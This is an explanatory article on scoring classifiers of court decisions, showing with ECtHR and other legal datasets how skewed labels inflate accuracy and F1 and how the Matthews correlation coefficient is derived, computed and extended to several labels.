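# Accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient in the classification of court decisions

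## What does a classifier of court decisions do, and why are its labels uneven?

A classifier of court decisions is a program that assigns a legal text a label from a fixed list, such as violation or no violation, granted or denied, contract or tort. Researchers mostly evaluate these programs by accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is another measure, the correlation between the program's labels and the true ones. The two measures can differ widely when one label is much more common than the others, as it is in many collections of court decisions.

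Much of the research uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers on labelling court outcomes. At least 27 studied the ECtHR, while the largest group, 78 papers, studied Chinese courts.

### What the labels describe

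The best-known task is to label the outcome of a case from its facts. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) took about 11,500 cases from the public database of the European Court of Human Rights, extracted the facts from each, and paired them with the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the court found violated, if any. The task can be to predict whether the state violated any article at all, which articles it violated, or whether it violated one particular article, as Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) explain in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*.

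Other programs label what a document is about. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from American civil suits and asked a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the same set of questions about each one. One question was about the area of law, and the suits fell into seven areas, including tort, contract and bankruptcy.

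A program can also look for a single rule or factor in a passage. Lera and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether a filing showed an admission of liability. Outcome labels can be based on such factors. Medvedeva and McBride describe a system that derives fair-trial outcomes from a tree of factors, and they object that the user must first answer questions about those factors that only a judge can settle with authority. The user's answers therefore put part of the decision into the input.

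### Forecasting a decision and identifying one

Very few papers on the outcome task predict court decisions, though most describe their work as prediction. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of their 171 papers, about 7%, clearly worked from information that existed before the judgment. Most of the others gave the program the facts as stated in the judgment. Judges write that statement after hearing both sides and settling the disputed points, and they leave out whatever is irrelevant to the legal rule. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing has no such text. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols therefore proposed separate names: outcome identification for finding the verdict in a text that contains it, outcome-based categorisation for sorting decided cases by verdict, and outcome forecasting for cases still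 open.

Medvedeva and McBride cite an experiment on Strasbourg cases in which the best model reached an F1 of 0.92 on facts from final judgments but only 0.64 on the facts the court publishes soon after a complaint arrives. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, both defined below.) Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that hints in the judgment text may not explain the whole drop, because early documents may also lack information that the decision later depended on.

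Their own experiment used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, each labeled win, loss or other. They had a language model pick out 200 three-word phrases that hint at the result, such as "claimant failed to", and trained a classifier on those phrases alone. It reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the three labels) of 0.561, against 0.623 for a classifier trained on all 5,000 phrases. When they removed the 200 phrases and trained again, the score was still 0.616. So the classifier can get most of its score from the hints alone, but it does nearly as well without them. The second finding is less certain because some hints probably stayed in the text. When a law professor checked a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's choices matched the professor's on only 53% of them.

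Predicting the outcome of a suit that is still pending is harder. Lera and colleagues gave their model only what was on file at each point in the suit. It chose correctly among win, loss and settlement for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common outcome.

Identifying the outcome of a decided case is still useful for counting how often a court rules each way. Watson and colleagues had a language model read the judgments to label 32,030 training claims. But a high score on this task is no evidence that the program could advise a litigant.

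### Trained and prompted classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled cases. The simpler classifiers that Watson and colleagues built count the words or phrases in each text, give more weight to phrases that few texts share, and fit a coefficient to each phrase so that the weighted sum separates wins from losses. Neural networks replace the counts with a numerical representation of the text, learned from large amounts of other writing. Both kinds also learn how common each label is in the training cases. A program trained mostly on violations tends to predict "violation" unless its builders correct for that, for example by penalising mistakes on the rare label more heavily.

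A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives the case and an instruction, with no training on the task. Watson and colleagues told DeepSeek, an inexpensive open-weight model, to return exactly one of three labels, and in one condition added five worked examples to the prompt. It scored 0.47 without the examples and 0.54 with them. Both scores were below those of the best trained classifiers, while legal experts scored about 0.51 from the same summaries. Results from one inexpensive model are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform. Another problem with prompted models is that many judgments are public, so the model may have seen the test cases during its general training, and a correct answer may then reflect memorization.

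### The confusion matrix

To grade either kind of program, researchers compare its answers with the true labels in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose a program labels 100 human rights cases, and the court found a violation in 80 of them and no violation in 20. Here "violation" is the positive class, the label that counts as "yes". "Positive" does not imply approval.

Of the 80 cases with a violation, the program labels 72 "violation" (true positives, TP) and 8 "no violation" (false negatives, FN). Of the 20 cases without a violation, it labels 10 "violation" (false positives, FP) and 10 "no violation" (true negatives, TN).

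| | Program: violation | Program: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court: violation | 72 (TP) | 8 (FN) | 80 |
| Court: no violation | 10 (FP) | 10 (TN) | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

All the basic rates come from these four cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases with the right label: (72 + 10) / 100 = 82%.
- Prevalence is the share of cases whose true label is the positive class: 80 / 100 = 80%. It describes the docket and is fixed before the program runs.
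- Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the program labels correctly: 72 / 80 = 90%. Recall is another name for the same number.
- Specificity is the share of true non-violations that it labels correctly: 10 / 20 = 50%.
- Precision is the share of its "violation" labels that are right: 72 / 82, or about 88%.

This program misses half of the cases in which the state did nothing wrong, and its accuracy of 82% barely registers the fact. The reason is visible if one rewrites accuracy as an average weighted by prevalence:

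accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The program's accuracy on the docket above is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the same program kept its sensitivity and specificity on a docket split evenly between the two outcomes, its accuracy would fall to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Some measures also depend on which class is treated as positive. If "no violation" were the positive class, sensitivity and specificity would swap values and precision would drop to 10 / 18, about 56%, while accuracy would stay at 82%. The matrix grows with the number of labels, so an employment claim with three possible outcomes needs nine cells.

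### How uneven the labels are

The invented docket is close to the real one. Steging and colleagues used the ECtHR open data, a public collection updated monthly, and reported that 81.55% of its 14,910 cases had a violation. A program that always answered "violation" would therefore be right about four times in five. The share of violations varies by article.

| Article of the Convention | Cases | Share with a violation |
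|---|---|---|
| 2 (life) | 1,212 | 80.94% |
| 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) | 3,489 | 81.00% |
| 5 (liberty and security) | 3,165 | 84.27% |
| 6 (fair trial) | 8,272 | 87.51% |
| 8 (private and family life) | 1,841 | 71.75% |
| 10 (expression) | 789 | 76.05% |
| 11 (assembly and association) | 340 | 84.71% |
| 13 (effective remedy) | 2,309 | 91.51% |
| 14 (discrimination) | 578 | 47.23% |
| Any article | 14,910 | 81.55% |

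The article rows add up to more than 14,910 because one case can raise several articles. Only discrimination complaints come out near even.

Tasks with many labels can be far more uneven. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes a set of 11,000 Strasbourg judgments with labels for ten Convention articles. The most common label occurs 114.7 times as often as the rarest. Article 6 appears on 52.3% of the training cases, and the next most common label on 15.8%.

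Most of the skew in Strasbourg arises before judgment. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), the court disposed of 38,573 applications that year and declared 31,562 of them, or 82%, inadmissible or struck them out. The remaining 7,011 led to only 914 judgments, because the court joins similar complaints. The court's *Violations by Article and by State* lists 816 of the 914, or 89%, as finding at least one violation and 80 as finding none. A dataset of judgments therefore leaves out most of the weak complaints.

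The same table shows that the share of judgments finding a violation varies widely by respondent state. The court found a violation in 153 of 156 judgments against Russia and in 160 of 164 against Ukraine, and those two states account for about a third of the year's judgments. The figure was 10 of 20 for France and 4 of 10 for the United Kingdom. A classifier could learn a good deal about the label from the name of the state.

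In ordinary civil courts, the parties do much to determine which disputes reach a decision. Lera and colleagues summarise a 1984 model by Priest and Klein, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than a settlement would save them. That happens most often in close cases, which would tend to split trial outcomes roughly evenly. Studies of actual win rates support the idea of selection but do not find a uniform 50%. In the American data of Lera and colleagues, plaintiffs lost 44% of cases, won 22% and settled 34%. Most studies leave out settlements, which here would leave two losses for every win. Criminal courts are more one-sided, and Bex and Prakken note that more than 90% of the criminal cases decided in court end in conviction. Outcomes at the UK Employment Tribunal are more even, with 48.8% of claims lost, 39.5% won and 11.7%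 ending some other way.

Publication filters the cases again because, as Medvedeva and McBride point out, many countries and courts publish only some of their decisions. The published ones may not have the same mix of outcomes as the rest. Appeals also filter cases, since not everyone who could appeal does so. Datasets can leave out further decisions because of their language. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, downloaded about 390,000 entries from the Strasbourg court's database and kept 89,000 after discarding documents not in English and entries with corrupted metadata.

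The builders of a dataset then make choices that can change the label mix as much as anything the court does. Quemy (2018), in *European Court of Human Rights Open Data project*, kept only cases whose recorded conclusion contains the words "violation" or "no violation", and dropped those in which the court found both for different aspects of the same article. The share of violations in his dataset ranges from 64% under Article 34 to 93% under Article 1. Namazov and colleagues also excluded inadmissible and struck-out cases because the court never ruled on their merits, although some older datasets had counted such cases as non-violations. They ended with 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations, a violation share of 91%. Chalkidis and colleagues reported a share of about 66% for the same court's database, and used that mix in their test set but an even split in training. According to *The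 Judge Variable* (2025), a well-known early study of the court from 2016 used 584 cases, half of them violations.

The unit of counting has a similar effect. In the data of Lera and colleagues, plaintiff losses are the most common outcome when counted by case. Their test set counts documents instead and covers only the most recent suits, and its most common outcome is settlement, at 45%.

Many researchers balance the labels on purpose. Steging and colleagues deleted violation cases at random until the two outcomes were equal in number. This stops a program from gaining an advantage by favoring the more common label, but it discards a lot of data. Under Article 13, roughly 400 of 2,309 cases remain. The program is also tested on cases of which half are non-violations, although the court finds no violation in fewer than one in ten Article 13 cases.

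## How can a model that ignores the case score over 80%?

A model can do this by always giving the most common answer. Steging and colleagues point out that always answering "violation" on their Strasbourg data gives an accuracy of 81.55%. From a legal point of view, they call such a model "extremely irresponsible and poorly designed". A model that has learned very little can behave in nearly the same way and still have a respectable accuracy.

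### Where the common label gets its weight

The formula given earlier for accuracy, an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, follows from counting the cases. A docket of N cases has prevalence × N violations, so

TP = sensitivity × prevalence × N

The remaining (1 − prevalence) × N cases are non-violations, so

TN = specificity × (1 − prevalence) × N

Accuracy is (TP + TN) / N. Once the two expressions go in, N cancels:

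accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

*Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) sets out these steps for programs that predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. The algebra is the same for court cases. On the Strasbourg docket, sensitivity has a weight of 0.8155 and specificity 0.1845, so a one-point gain in sensitivity raises accuracy about 4.4 times as much as a one-point gain in specificity. A model that got every non-violation wrong would gain only about 18 points of accuracy by getting them all right.

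The identity can also take the form

accuracy = specificity + prevalence × (sensitivity − specificity)

If a model's sensitivity and specificity are fixed, its accuracy changes linearly with the share of positive cases, from the specificity when no case is positive to the sensitivity when every case is. Unless the two rates are equal, a change in the docket therefore changes accuracy by itself, and it can hide a real change in the model. Guesné and colleagues construct an example in which a model does worse on both classes in a second test set, but its accuracy rises because the share of positive cases has fallen from 90% to 60%. For instance, a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.89 give an accuracy of 0.73 when 90% of cases are positive, while lower rates of 0.68 and 0.85 give an accuracy of 0.75 when 60% are.

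Whoever assembled the test set therefore chose the weights. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* makes this objection to accuracy in medicine, where researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to enrol, and the resulting figure may not hold for a population with a different mix. Datasets from the Strasbourg court have the same problem. A model that always answers "violation" would score 91% on the judgments that Namazov and colleagues collected and 50% on any balanced set.

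### Three models on one docket

The 14,910 cases of Steging and colleagues contain 12,159 violations and 2,751 non-violations. Suppose three models label these cases. Model A always answers "violation". Model B almost always does too, so it labels 98% of the violations correctly but only 5% of the non-violations. Model C labels 75% of each class correctly.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
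| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| TP | 12,159 | 11,916 | 9,119 |
| FN | 0 | 243 | 3,040 |
| TN | 0 | 138 | 2,063 |
| FP | 2,751 | 2,613 | 688 |
| Accuracy | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.750 |
| F1 for "violation" | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Model A has the highest accuracy and model C the lowest, but only C's answers are very informative about the case. The court found a violation in 81.6% of the cases and none in the other 18.4%. C's "violation" answers are right 93% of the time and its "no violation" answers 40% of the time, both above these base rates. Model B's "violation" answers are right 82.0% of the time, barely above the base rate. Its "no violation" answers are somewhat informative, since 36% of them are right, but it gives only 381 of them in 14,910 cases.

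Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so model C scores lower than model A. It correctly labels 2,063 non-violations that A gets wrong but mislabels 3,040 violations that A gets right, which leaves it with 977 fewer correct answers. A model is more accurate than the constant answer "violation" only if its true negatives outnumber its false negatives, meaning that more than half of its "no violation" answers are right. This is hard when only 18% of the cases are non-violations. Even if 45% of the cases a model labeled "no violation" were non-violations, those labels would make it less accurate than the constant answer.

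Improving on the non-violations alone would not bring model C up to the accuracy of a model that always finds a violation. If it got all 2,751 non-violations right and still found three violations in four, it would never wrongly find against a state, but it would have only 11,870 correct answers, or 79.6%.

Accuracy is a reasonable measure if every wrong label is equally bad and future dockets have the same mix of outcomes. By that measure model A is the best, with 2,751 mistakes compared with 3,728 for model C. Someone who needed one answer for every case should choose "violation", and would not need a classifier to do it. But people usually run a classifier to find out which cases differ from the rest, and model A does not help with that.

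The ranking also depends on the article. Model A, which gives every complaint the same answer, would score 91.5% on complaints under Article 13 (effective remedy) and 47.2% on complaints under Article 14 (discrimination). If model C kept its two rates at 75%, it would score 75% under every article and be more accurate than A only under Articles 8 and 14, where violations are least common.

### F1 has the same fault

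Researchers who distrust accuracy often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. (A harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers.) In terms of the confusion matrix,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Model A has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8155, which gives an F1 of 0.898. Steging and colleagues make the same calculation and remark that the constant rule would beat the state of the art. The comparison is a little unfair, because the neural network of Chalkidis and colleagues reached its F1 of 0.82 on test cases of which 66% were violations, and the constant rule's F1 on that mix would be about 0.80. Even so, a system trained on thousands of judgments should beat the constant rule by more than 0.02.

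F1 for "violation" ranks the three models on the docket above in the same order as accuracy does, with the informative one last, because its formula leaves out true negatives. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) traces this omission to the measure's use in information retrieval, where a search engine correctly passes over so many irrelevant documents that counting them would be uninformative. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) links a true-negative count of zero to detection problems, a natural setting for precision and recall. True negatives matter for court decisions because users want the classifier to recognize non-violations too. If the docket gained 10,000 more non-violations and model C labelled every one correctly, its accuracy would rise from 0.750 to 0.850, while its F1 would stay at 0.830.

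When the docket is fixed, F1 does take true negatives into account, because every non-violation that a model fails to recognize becomes a false positive. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* notes an exception when there are no true positives, since F1 is then zero whatever the other cells of the confusion matrix contain. For a docket like this one, true negatives affect F1 only slightly. A model that finds every violation has an F1 of 0.898 if it gets all 2,751 non-violations wrong and 1 if it gets them all right.

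Tuning for F1 can even push a weak model toward giving every case the same answer. Many classifiers give each case a score and answer "violation" above some cut-off, and researchers may choose the cut-off that produces the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a model has learned nothing and gives every case the same score, expected F1 is highest when it labels every case positive. Tuning would then turn it into model A, with an F1 close to 1 if the positive class is very common and close to 0 if it is very rare.

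The F1 score therefore depends heavily on which label counts as positive. With "no violation" as the positive class, models A, B and C have F1 scores of 0, 0.09 and 0.53. If a paper reports F1 only for the common label, a model that gives that label by default looks better than it is.

### Comparison with a constant rule

An easy first safeguard is to report the majority-class baseline next to a model's accuracy. On the Strasbourg docket, that baseline is model A's 0.816. Model B's 81% accuracy may impress a reader who doesn't know that always predicting the most common outcome scores about the same.

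*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda et al., 2025) turned two databases of US Supreme Court and Courts of Appeals decisions, already labelled by human coders, into 260 labelling tasks called CaselawQA. Some tasks are simple, such as identifying the area of law. Others need more judgment, such as deciding whether an opinion overruled a precedent or whether its outcome was liberal or conservative.

Many of these tasks had one dominant label, so the researchers randomly discarded examples of it until it was no more common than all the other labels together. A constant rule then could not score above 50% on any task, and it averaged 40%. On one appeals court task, they kept only 0.13% of the examples with the dominant label. That label must originally have outnumbered the rest by more than 700 to one, so a constant rule would have been right about 99.9% of the time. Their trained model scored 91.7%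 on the reduced set, which corresponds to 100.0% on the original mix.

The first evaluation, in the version of *Lawma* that went out for peer review, covered 28 language models, and only a few did significantly better than the constant rule. GPT-4, the strongest, averaged 62.0%, and Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, averaged 60%. LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, averaged 24%, below the constant rule's 40%. When the dominant labels were left at full size, the change in label mix alone raised GPT-4's average to 77% and LegalBERT's to 54%.

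Those scores are out of date. They came from older models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. In the published paper, the researchers let the models reason step by step. The large models averaged between 70% and 78%, far above the constant rule's 40%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the highest of them. Lawma 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on these tasks, reached 87%.

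The averages still hid many failures. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 71%, but on 88 of the 260 tasks (34%) it did not do significantly better than the constant rule. In a revision of April 2025, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the much larger Llama 3.1 405B averaged 76% and failed to beat the constant rule on 58 tasks (22%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 78% but did no better than the rule at classifying the lower court's decision as liberal or conservative. Its average would have been no use to someone who needed that label, so the comparison has to be made task by task.

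Newer models would probably do better on CaselawQA. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard* with 88.56%, but that benchmark covers a different set of legal tasks, so the figure is not comparable with the ones above. It is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the model beats a constant rule on any given task.

Comparing a model's accuracy with the baseline can also mislead. The baseline always predicts the most common label, but a language model given only one case and an instruction has no information about which label that is. It may therefore score below the baseline and still tell cases apart quite well. Models B and C have accuracies of 0.808 and 0.750, both below the baseline of 0.816. A researcher relying on this comparison would rightly reject B but would also reject C, even though C's MCC of 0.41 shows that it tells cases apart much better than B,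 whose MCC is 0.07.

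## What does the Matthews correlation coefficient measure?

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient of statistics, the same quantity a researcher might compute for height and weight, applied to two variables that can each take only two values. In terms of the confusion matrix,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The four sums under the root are the column and row totals of the matrix. The score runs from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right. A score of 0 means the program's answers have no association with the court's decisions.

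### Deriving the formula

Give each case two numbers. The first is 1 if the court found a violation and 0 if it did not. The second is 1 if the program answers "violation" and 0 if it does not. The Pearson correlation of the two is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and with variables that are only ever 0 or 1 each of these parts is simple:

- The mean of the court's variable is the prevalence, p. The mean of the program's variable is q, the share of cases that the program labels "violation".
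- Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the court's variable has variance p − p², or p(1 − p). The program's has variance q(1 − q).
- The covariance is the mean of the two variables' product, minus the product of their means. The product is 1 only for true positives, so the covariance is TP/N − pq.

Therefore

MCC = (TP/N − pq) / √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

Replacing p with (TP + FN)/N and q with (TP + FP)/N turns the covariance into (TP × TN − FP × FN)/N². The denominator also has a factor of 1/N², so the two factors cancel and leave the formula in counts.

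The term pq is the share of all cases that would be true positives, on average, if a program assigned its "violation" labels at random. Of the three models compared earlier on 14,910 Strasbourg cases, model C gives that label to 9,807 cases. Assigned at random, those labels would produce about 7,998 true positives. Model C gets 9,119, which is 1,121 more. Model B would get 11,848 by chance and gets 11,916, only 68 more. Model A, which always answers "violation", gets all 12,159, the same number as by chance. Accuracy counts all of these as correct answers, while MCC is calculated from the excess over chance, which is zero for model A.

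The calculation for models B and C uses only the counts in their confusion matrices. In both matrices, the court's decisions total 12,159 violations and 2,751 non-violations.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| TP × TN | 11,916 × 138 = 1,644,408 | 9,119 × 2,063 = 18,812,497 |
| FP × FN | 2,613 × 243 = 634,959 | 688 × 3,040 = 2,091,520 |
| Difference | 1,009,449 | 16,720,977 |
| Labelled "violation" | 14,529 | 9,807 |
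| Labelled "no violation" | 381 | 5,103 |
| Root of the product of the four totals | about 13,607,000 | about 40,914,000 |
| MCC | 0.07 | 0.41 |

MCC ranks the two models in the opposite order from accuracy, and by a wide margin. It is also the same whichever label counts as positive, because exchanging the labels swaps TP with TN and FP with FN, which leaves the numerator and denominator of the formula unchanged. Model C's F1 drops when the labels are exchanged, but its MCC stays at 0.41.

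### From smallpox tables to protein structure

The formula is much older than its present name. The British statistician Udny Yule set out the derivation above in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912), treating each medical record as containing 0 or 1 vaccinated patients and 0 or 1 recoveries. He applied the formula to smallpox epidemics, including one in Sheffield in 1887–88, where the correlation between vaccination and recovery was 0.48 across 4,703 cases.

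Yule admits that the formula appeared twice in his 1900 memoir, where he failed to recognise it as the correlation coefficient of the table. Karl Pearson published it a few months later and also failed to recognise this, though he noticed that it could serve as a measure of association. When the anthropologist Franz Boas derived it directly in 1909, Pearson replied that it was not a true correlation.

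Yule leaned towards other coefficients, partly because this one changes with the proportion of patients vaccinated. One of his alternatives, Q, is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / (TP × TN + FP × FN). Q is unaffected by such changes, but it reaches 1 when there are no false positives or no false negatives. Suppose a program recognised a single non-violation among the Strasbourg cases and called everything else a violation. It would have no false negatives, so its Q would be 1, but its MCC would be 0.02. MCC is clearly better than Q for catching programs that fall back on a default label.

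In 1975 the biochemist Brian Matthews used the coefficient to compare predictions of the structure of a protein, the lysozyme of the virus T4, with the structure found by X-ray crystallography. Eleven predictions of where the protein's helices lay had correlations between 0.14 and 0.42. Statisticians know the same quantity as the phi coefficient. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) traces its adoption as a standard measure in machine learning to a proposal in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration later made it the main measure in two large projects on genetic data.

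### Why default answers score near zero

A second form of the formula makes the treatment of default labels easier to see. The share of true positives, TP/N, is sensitivity × p. The share of cases labelled "violation" is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Once these go into the covariance, TP/N − pq, it simplifies to p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1). Dividing by the standard deviations gives

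MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the same expression in a different way. They call the part in the first brackets bookmaker informedness. It equals the share of violations that the program labels "violation" minus the share of non-violations that it labels "violation", so it is zero when the two shares are equal.

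A program that answers "violation" in a randomly chosen 95% of cases would, on average, correctly classify 95% of the violations and 5% of the non-violations. Its accuracy on the Strasbourg docket would be about 78%, but its informedness would be 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0. The MCC is informedness multiplied by a square root, so it would also be 0.

The square root compares how one-sided the two sets of labels are. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the court's decisions split evenly, and q(1 − q) is largest when the program's answers do. The root is greater than 1 if the program's answers are more one-sided than the court's, and below 1 if they are less so. Guesné and colleagues emphasise that, because the root contains p, MCC varies with prevalence even if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

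For model C, informedness is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. It labels 66% of cases "violation", while the court found a violation in 82%, so the root is 0.82 and the MCC is 0.50 × 0.82 = 0.41. For model B, informedness is 0.98 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.03. It labels 97% of cases "violation", so the root is 2.46 and the MCC is 0.03 × 2.46 = 0.07.

The root more than doubles the score of model B, the program with the stronger habit, because MCC also depends on how reliable each kind of answer is. Model B's "no violation" answers are right about twice as often as random ones would be. This barely affects informedness because there are so few of those answers, but it raises a companion measure, markedness. Markedness is the share of "violation" answers that are right plus the share of "no violation" answers that are right, minus 1. It is 0.18 for model B and 0.33 for model C. MCC is the geometric mean of informedness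 and markedness, the square root of their product, with a minus sign if both are negative. This relation already appears in Yule's paper, under other names.

### When the formula gives 0/0

Model A never predicts "no violation", so its TN and FN are both zero. The numerator is 12,159 × 0 − 2,751 × 0 = 0. One of the four sums under the square root, TN + FN, is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the MCC is undefined.

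The usual convention is to report 0. Chicco and Jurman justify this by replacing the two empty cells with a very small number, ε. The numerator then shrinks in proportion to ε but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio approaches 0 as ε does. A concrete example also supports 0. Suppose model A changed one of its 14,910 answers to "no violation". Its MCC would be 0.017 if that answer was right and −0.004 if it was wrong. If the case were picked at random, the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, would be exactly 0.

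Software often applies the convention without notifying the user. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, tested a rule that always answers "negative" on 10,000 cases, of which 100 were positive. The formula is undefined in this case, but version 1.9.1 of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returned 0.000. They advise researchers to report the library, its version and the options they chose.

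A paper should also state when the coefficient is undefined, for instance by printing "0 (undefined, one label only)". A 0 alone could also come from a program that assigns both labels at random, which needs a different fix. A program that always gives one label may be scoring the cases sensibly but have a badly placed cut-off. Moving the cut-off will not help a program whose answers are random.

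Counting undefined values as 0 also affects averages. Suppose a program has an MCC of 0.40 under each of five Convention articles and gives a constant answer under four others. Its average MCC is 0.22 if the undefined values count as 0, and 0.40 if the researcher leaves them out.

The case is harder when every true label is the same as well. Chicco and Jurman would then give a program 1 if it labels everything correctly and −1 if it labels everything wrongly. This is hard to defend, because if ε replaces the three empty cells, as in their own method, the score for an entirely correct program tends to ½, not 1. The case is also realistic for human rights judgments, since the court finds a violation in nearly every judgment against some states. A small test set for one state could easily contain only violations, and a program that always answered "violation" would then receive a perfect MCC.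 It is safer to report that association cannot be measured on such a test set.

### What a high score requires

Chicco and Jurman's main argument for MCC is that it is high only if the program does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, in proportion to the size of each class. Their clearest example, case A1, has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. The program labels 90 of the sick patients correctly, but it also labels all 9 healthy people as sick.

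| Case A1 | |
|---|---|
| TP, FN, TN, FP | 90, 1, 0, 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.95 |
| MCC | −0.03 |

Accuracy and F1 both suggest an excellent program, although it has not recognised a single healthy person. (The paper's text says it recognised one, but the matrix has none. With one, the MCC would be 0.20, a reminder of how much a single case can matter in a small class.)

MCC squared equals informedness times markedness. Neither can exceed 1, so if MCC is positive, each is at least MCC squared. Sensitivity and specificity can't be lower than informedness, and the shares of positive and negative predictions that are correct can't be lower than markedness. All four rates are therefore at least MCC squared. If MCC is 0.90, each rate is at least 81%, and if MCC is above 0.71, each is more than half.

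At lower values of MCC, the guarantee is weak. An MCC of 0.41 ensures only that each rate is at least 17%. In another of Chicco and Jurman's invented cases, a program finds 2 of 11 sick patients and correctly clears 88 of 89 healthy people. Its MCC is 0.31, which they take as a sign of poor quality. But the MCC of model C, which gets three quarters of each class right, is not much higher, at 0.41. Very different programs can have middling MCCs, so a reader needs sensitivity and specificity to tell them apart.

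Chicco and Jurman also tried five classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. K-nearest neighbours had the highest accuracy (0.80) and F1 (0.87), but gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, had the highest MCC (0.55, against 0.48 for k-nearest neighbours). Gradient boosting recognised 69% of the healthy people and 85% of the patients, compared with 52% and 92% for k-nearest neighbours. Each test set had only about a dozen people, so the experiment is poor evidence about which method is better, but it does show that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first on real data.

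Baygin and colleagues show how true negatives affect MCC by varying only their number. They hold true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each, so F1 is always 0.90. MCC is −0.10 with no true negatives, 0.40 with 10, and 0.90 with 10,000.

### More than two labels

Many court outcomes have three or more labels. The usual extension of MCC, which Gorodkin proposed in 2004, keeps the comparison with chance. Write p_k for the share of cases whose true label is k and q_k for the share that the program labels k. Then

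MCC = (accuracy − Σ p_k q_k) / √[(1 − Σ p_k²)(1 − Σ q_k²)]

where each sum runs over all the labels. The term Σ p_k q_k is the accuracy that the program could expect if it dealt out its labels at random in the same proportions. With two labels the expression reduces to the ordinary MCC.

Suppose a program labels 100 applications as granted, partly granted or denied:

| | Program: granted | Program: partly granted | Program: denied | Total |
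|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court: granted | 14 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Court: partly granted | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Court: denied | 3 | 4 | 53 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |

The program's accuracy is (14 + 4 + 53) / 100 = 0.71. Chance would give an accuracy of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.485, so the numerator is 0.71 − 0.485 = 0.225. The two brackets under the square root are 1 − (0.25² + 0.15² + 0.60²) = 0.555 and 1 − (0.20² + 0.10² + 0.70²) = 0.46. The square root of their product is 0.505, so the MCC is 0.225 / 0.505 = 0.45.

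A program that always answered "denied" would have an accuracy and a chance accuracy of 0.60, so its numerator would be 0. The second bracket would also be 0, and the score would be undefined for the same reason as model A's.

The formula uses only the correct answers and the totals, so it ignores the order of the outcomes. Calling a granted application "denied" is no worse in itself than calling it "partly granted", though a lawyer would probably consider the first mistake worse. With three or more labels, the score may also be unable to reach −1, because a wrong answer no longer determines the right one.

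scikit-learn's *matthews_corrcoef* accepts two labels or more, but papers also report other scores under the same name. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, distinguish Gorodkin's version from two averages. Macro-averaged MCC computes the two-label MCC for each label against all the others and takes the mean. In the example the three values are 0.52 for granted, 0.23 for partly granted and 0.49 for denied, with a mean of 0.41. The separate values are useful because they expose the program's weakness on partial grants, where it gets only 4 of 15 right.

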